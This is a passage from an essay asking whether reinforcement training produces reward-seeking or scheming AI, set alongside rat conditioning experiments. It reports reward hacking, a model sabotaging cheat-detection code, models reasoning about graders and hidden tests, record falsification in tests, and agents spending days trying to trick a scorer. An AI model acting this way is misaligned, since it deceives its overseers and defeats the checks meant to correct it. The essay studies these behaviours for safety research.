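In 2024 Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues followed several circuits, including the one for names, through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using copies the developers had saved along the way. The attention heads in these circuits acquired their abilities during training, at similar points in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes lost a role and others took it over, but the overall method stayed much the same. This looks more like building abilities than selecting from existing ones, although training could still have built up the heads that had a slight early advantage.

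Gradient descent cannot improve a head if small changes in the head's activity have no effect on the output, so a completely dormant backup head must have acquired its skill while it was not dormant. It might have done so before the main heads took over, on other kinds of sentence, or during training steps when dropout had silenced the main heads. Switching off the main heads in each copy of a model saved during training would show when the backups first became able to replace them.

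Another test could adapt Turney and Lichtman's experiment, in which destroying the winning nerve ending let the losing one grow back. A researcher could suppress the strongest head during training and see whether a rival grows in its place. If one did, that would show that the heads compete to reduce the same error, as selection among them requires, but not that the rival's ability was there at the start.

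In reinforcement learning, it is much easier to check whether the alternatives existed before selection, because anyone can read a model's answers before training scores them. If the model already solves a problem by two sound methods before reinforcement learning begins, the alternatives came first. But ordinary policy-gradient training tends to settle on one good method, so finding many at the end could mean that selection among them was weak.

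## Whether training selects for reward-seeking

A language model that writes correct code may be trying to help the user, trying to get a good score, or doing neither, and its answers don't show which. A *reward-seeking system* chooses actions because it expects them to earn a reward. Some AI safety researchers argue that reinforcement tends to select such systems. Others reply that this argument misunderstands what reinforcement does.

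### The case that training favours reward-seekers

In 2022 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made this argument in *Without specific countermeasures*, using an imagined company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of task with human feedback. To do advanced research, Alex has to understand the world well, including that it is a model in training and that its judges make systematic mistakes. Honest work usually scores well, but sometimes a flattering or deceptive answer scores better. A model that works out what the judges will reward and gives them that answer gets the higher score in both cases. Cotra concludes that training pushes Alex to "play the training game", appearing safe while manipulating people when that raises its score. She assumes that Magma takes only basic and obvious precautions.

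In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two reasons a system might play this game. It might value reward for its own sake, or it might want something else and pursue reward as a means to it. For example, it might want its designers to get raises and know that its high scores will help them. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it seeks reward so that it, or other systems with similar values, will have power later.

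Reward-seeking also has the advantage of being general. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a collection of narrow habits can score as well as a reward-seeker on familiar tasks. On a new task the habits may all fail, while a reward-seeker can still work out what will score well. Training on varied tasks should therefore strengthen reward-seeking, much as a language model learns general patterns because they help it predict more texts than memorized passages do.

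Suppose a model's answers come from one of three motives. The first is to do what the user asked. The second is the same, plus a habit of exploiting one particular fault in the grader, the program or person that scores the answers. The third is to work out what the grader wants and supply it. The fault affects 1 percent of tasks, and on those the first motive scores 0 and the other two score 1. On all other tasks every motive scores 1. If the model chooses among the motives with a softmax, a natural gradient step of size 1 adds each motive's average score to its logit. The probabilities then change as follows:

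| Steps | Does the task | Does the task, with one habit | Seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

A small, steady advantage is enough to displace the motive the developers wanted. But the reward-seeker has no advantage over the habit, because the two always score the same. The example also makes the argument look simpler than it is, since a real model has no list of motives for training to select from.

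### What reinforcement strengthens

Rewarding an action makes it more likely, but that doesn't mean the animal or model now acts in order to be rewarded. Skinner explained actions by their past consequences instead of their future ones, and preferred the word "reinforcement" to "reward". "Reward" suggests payment under a contract, whereas "reinforcement" means only strengthening.

The AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar argument about artificial systems in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends and enjoy the first bite. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts led you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It doesn't create thoughts about reward. If you had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward would strengthen that thought too, making you a little more of a reward-seeker. For Turner, a true reward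 optimizer reliably prefers the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward.

Turner accepts that training selects for high reward but denies that this shows it selects for reward-seeking. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants to reach red objects will all do equally well.

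He also argues that an AI that cares about putting trash away would avoid pressing its own reward button, because the reward would teach it to care about the button instead. This argument is less convincing as a defence against reward-seeking. An AI that understands its training well enough to protect its aims might also seek high scores so that training leaves those aims alone, much as Carlsmith's schemers do.

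The way policy gradients work supports Turner's main point. The score only changes the weights, so the model never receives anything the way a dog receives a biscuit. Some writers therefore compare reinforcement to breeding the dogs that sit without giving them biscuits. That comparison goes too far in the other direction, because training changes a single network instead of selecting from a population.

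A system can also aim at a reward it never perceives, as a novelist can write for a prize awarded after her death. And how a system learns does not determine what it does afterwards. In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues used reinforcement to train a recurrent network on games in which it repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs. They gave the network its own earlier choices and rewards as input. After they froze its weights, the network could still adjust its behaviour to the rewards it got in a new game, trying both options and settling on the better one.

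In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, which adjust behaviour without using a model of the environment to plan ahead. By contrast, a chess program that searches for the moves most likely to win does choose them for their expected reward. He also acknowledged that he had not analysed the effect of starting from a pretrained language model. This is a large omission for current systems, because a model trained on human writing has already learned a good deal about tests, graders and cheating.

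### Rats and spoiled pellets

Skinner's theory raises the same question about animals, and psychologists found a way to test it. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and got another kind free. The experimenters then used injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill, to make some rats averse to the food they had worked for and the others averse to the free food. Each rat got the injection after the food it was meant to avoid. The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

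No food came during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing led to something unpleasant. If the food had only strengthened the habit of pressing, both groups should have pressed equally often. But the rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less, so they seem to have known which food the lever brought and to have stopped wanting it.

In 1982 Adams let some rats earn 100 sugar pellets by pressing a lever, one pellet for each press, and let others earn 500. After he made the pellets unpleasant, the rats that had earned 100 pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, but the rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked them.

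The reward schedule also matters. In 1983 Dickinson, D. J. Nicholas and Adams found that rats were more likely to keep pressing after the food had become unpleasant if they had learned on an interval schedule. Herrnstein's pigeons also worked on this kind of schedule, which gives an animal little evidence that the food depends on how often it responds.

Long training does not always produce habits. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats trained extensively on two actions, each earning a different food, still worked less for a food that had become unpleasant. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that people who had pressed buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they no longer wanted, while people trained for one day did not. Sanne de Wit and colleagues later reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extra training.

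Reinforcement can therefore produce both goal-directed behaviour and habits, and watching an animal press a lever during training does not show which it has produced. Even the goal-directed rats wanted a particular food rather than reinforcement in general. In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once, after a session of lever pressing. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the food again since the illness and found they now disliked it.

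The animal experiment closest to Turner's test dates from 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on a small current by pressing a lever. Some rats pressed hundreds of times an hour, so reinforcement alone, with no food or other benefit, can evidently keep an animal working. But the rats did not seek out the current beforehand, since the experimenters had given them the lever. Turner advises developers to keep the reward button away from an AI until it can understand what pressing it would do.

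### When the score and the task come apart

In the best-known experiment on artificial agents, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It had learned to run to the end of the level, which in training had always led to the coin and the reward, rather than to seek either of them.

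That agent was trained only on its game and had no concept of a grader, whereas language models do have that concept. Several recent experiments examine what language models learn from *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless reward hacking. Given a choice of graders, the models tended to pick the less knowledgeable ones, although the training examples included no such choices.

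In the same year Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then reinforced the model on tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. In one test, it tried 12 percent of the time to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated nearly always, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Training had reinforced much the same behaviour in both versions, so the difference in what the model learned must have come from how it interpreted that behaviour.

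Models' written reasoning also mentions graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported on a stretch of reinforcement that o3, one of the company's reasoning models, went through before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of answers in which o3's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though the training had included no such tests. More generally, o3's reasoning increasingly discussed how its work would be checked. On some coding tasks, it included speculation about hidden tests that would run after o3 finished.

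In one test this happened while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so the model was not just writing more about everything. The researchers also saw very little successful reward hacking during this training, so such hacking is unlikely to be what taught o3 to think about graders. Working out what a grader will check can also help a model do a task properly.

In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, later training reduced reasoning about oversight and scoring from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of answers, and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight and scoring, so it isn't clear that the training changed the model's aims.

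Some people doubt that reasoning about graders reveals a motive. In the 2026 discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant objects that any capable language model will consider where its input came from, and that it makes little sense to call some of these thoughts reasoning "outside" the scenario. Similarly, a student can notice that a question looks like an exam question without caring about the grade.

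A better test is to change what a model believes the grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain way of writing a loop and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured the *grader gap*, which is how much more often the first copy used the loop style that it was taught graders reward. If the first copy used it 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points.

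This resembles the test with the spoiled pellets, in which Adams and Dickinson changed how rats felt about a food without letting them learn anything new about the lever. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about graders without rewarding either coding style. In both cases, a system acting only on habit should behave as before. Skinner warned that describing the consequences of an action need not have the same effect as experiencing them, but a description was enough to change how these models behaved.

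The grader gap tended to grow across successive versions of o3 from the same kind of training, while the corresponding gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. The late version was also much more likely than the early one to let its beliefs about the grader decide whether it kept a promise. To check the method, the researchers used two models that others had deliberately trained to reward hack. The gap in one was 86 points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. The gap in the other changed far less, which matched its trainers' impression that it had learned the hacking less fully.

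These are the most direct measurements so far, and they suggest that reinforcement can make a model more reward-seeking. They come from one laboratory and its partners, mostly from one model that had not yet had safety training, and the main tests concerned minor choices of coding style. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking also covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

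Longer tasks give models more room to try to manipulate the scoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the reasoning of OpenAI agents involved in a July 2026 security incident. The investigation was done for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. This is much stronger evidence of models trying to manipulate a scorer than a few remarks about hidden tests, but it does not show why the agents cared about the result. They may have valued a high score, or they may have learned to finish whatever task they had by any method that passed the checks.

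### Selecting a behaviour and selecting for a motive

Sober's toy selected green balls because they were small. Reinforcement likewise selects answers because of their scores, and it strengthens a motive only through the answers that motive leads to. If two motives lead to the same answers, the scores give neither an advantage.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) compares two systems, one that seeks a high reward for the whole task and one that seeks only the reward that follows its current action. Language models usually get a single score at the end of a task, and in that case the two systems behave identically. On a later task that rewarded each step separately, the second system might sacrifice the overall result for a better score on one step.

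Predicting which motive training will produce requires something besides selection. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop seeking reward, and that this reasoning might fade because training never uses it, leaving a plain reward-seeker. In *The behavioral selection model*, simplicity also favours a single general aim, while speed favours narrow habits, which take less reasoning. A counting argument favours schemers, because many different long-term goals would each give a system a reason to seek reward. These are what Staddon and Simmelhag call principles of variation, and nobody has measured them well for language models.

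The precedent of operant conditioning therefore supports the claim that training selects rewarded behaviour. It gives no reason to expect that training will usually produce a desire for reinforcement, but it doesn't rule that out. The o3 results show that models do write out guesses about the grader, and if the answer then scores well, training reinforces those guesses too. Turner's mechanism is thus a reason to expect some reward-seeking in the models that many companies now train.

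The difference between motives matters most in situations unlike training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out that a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get what it wants when they became available, whereas a model with a patchwork of habits tuned to training would be unlikely to carry out a new strategy. Developers cannot tell which kind of model they have just from seeing it reward hack.

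Redwood Research proposes that developers could use an "honest test" to find out whether a model seeks reward, by actually giving it control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A model that cared only about its current reward should accept the offer, even if this led the developers to discard it. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training the model not to accept may teach it to disbelieve later offers.

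When developers choose which version of a model to release, they are likely to reject one that is recognizably a reward-seeker. The versions they release might include models that do what their developers want, but also models that aim to be released and are willing to give up some reward for it.
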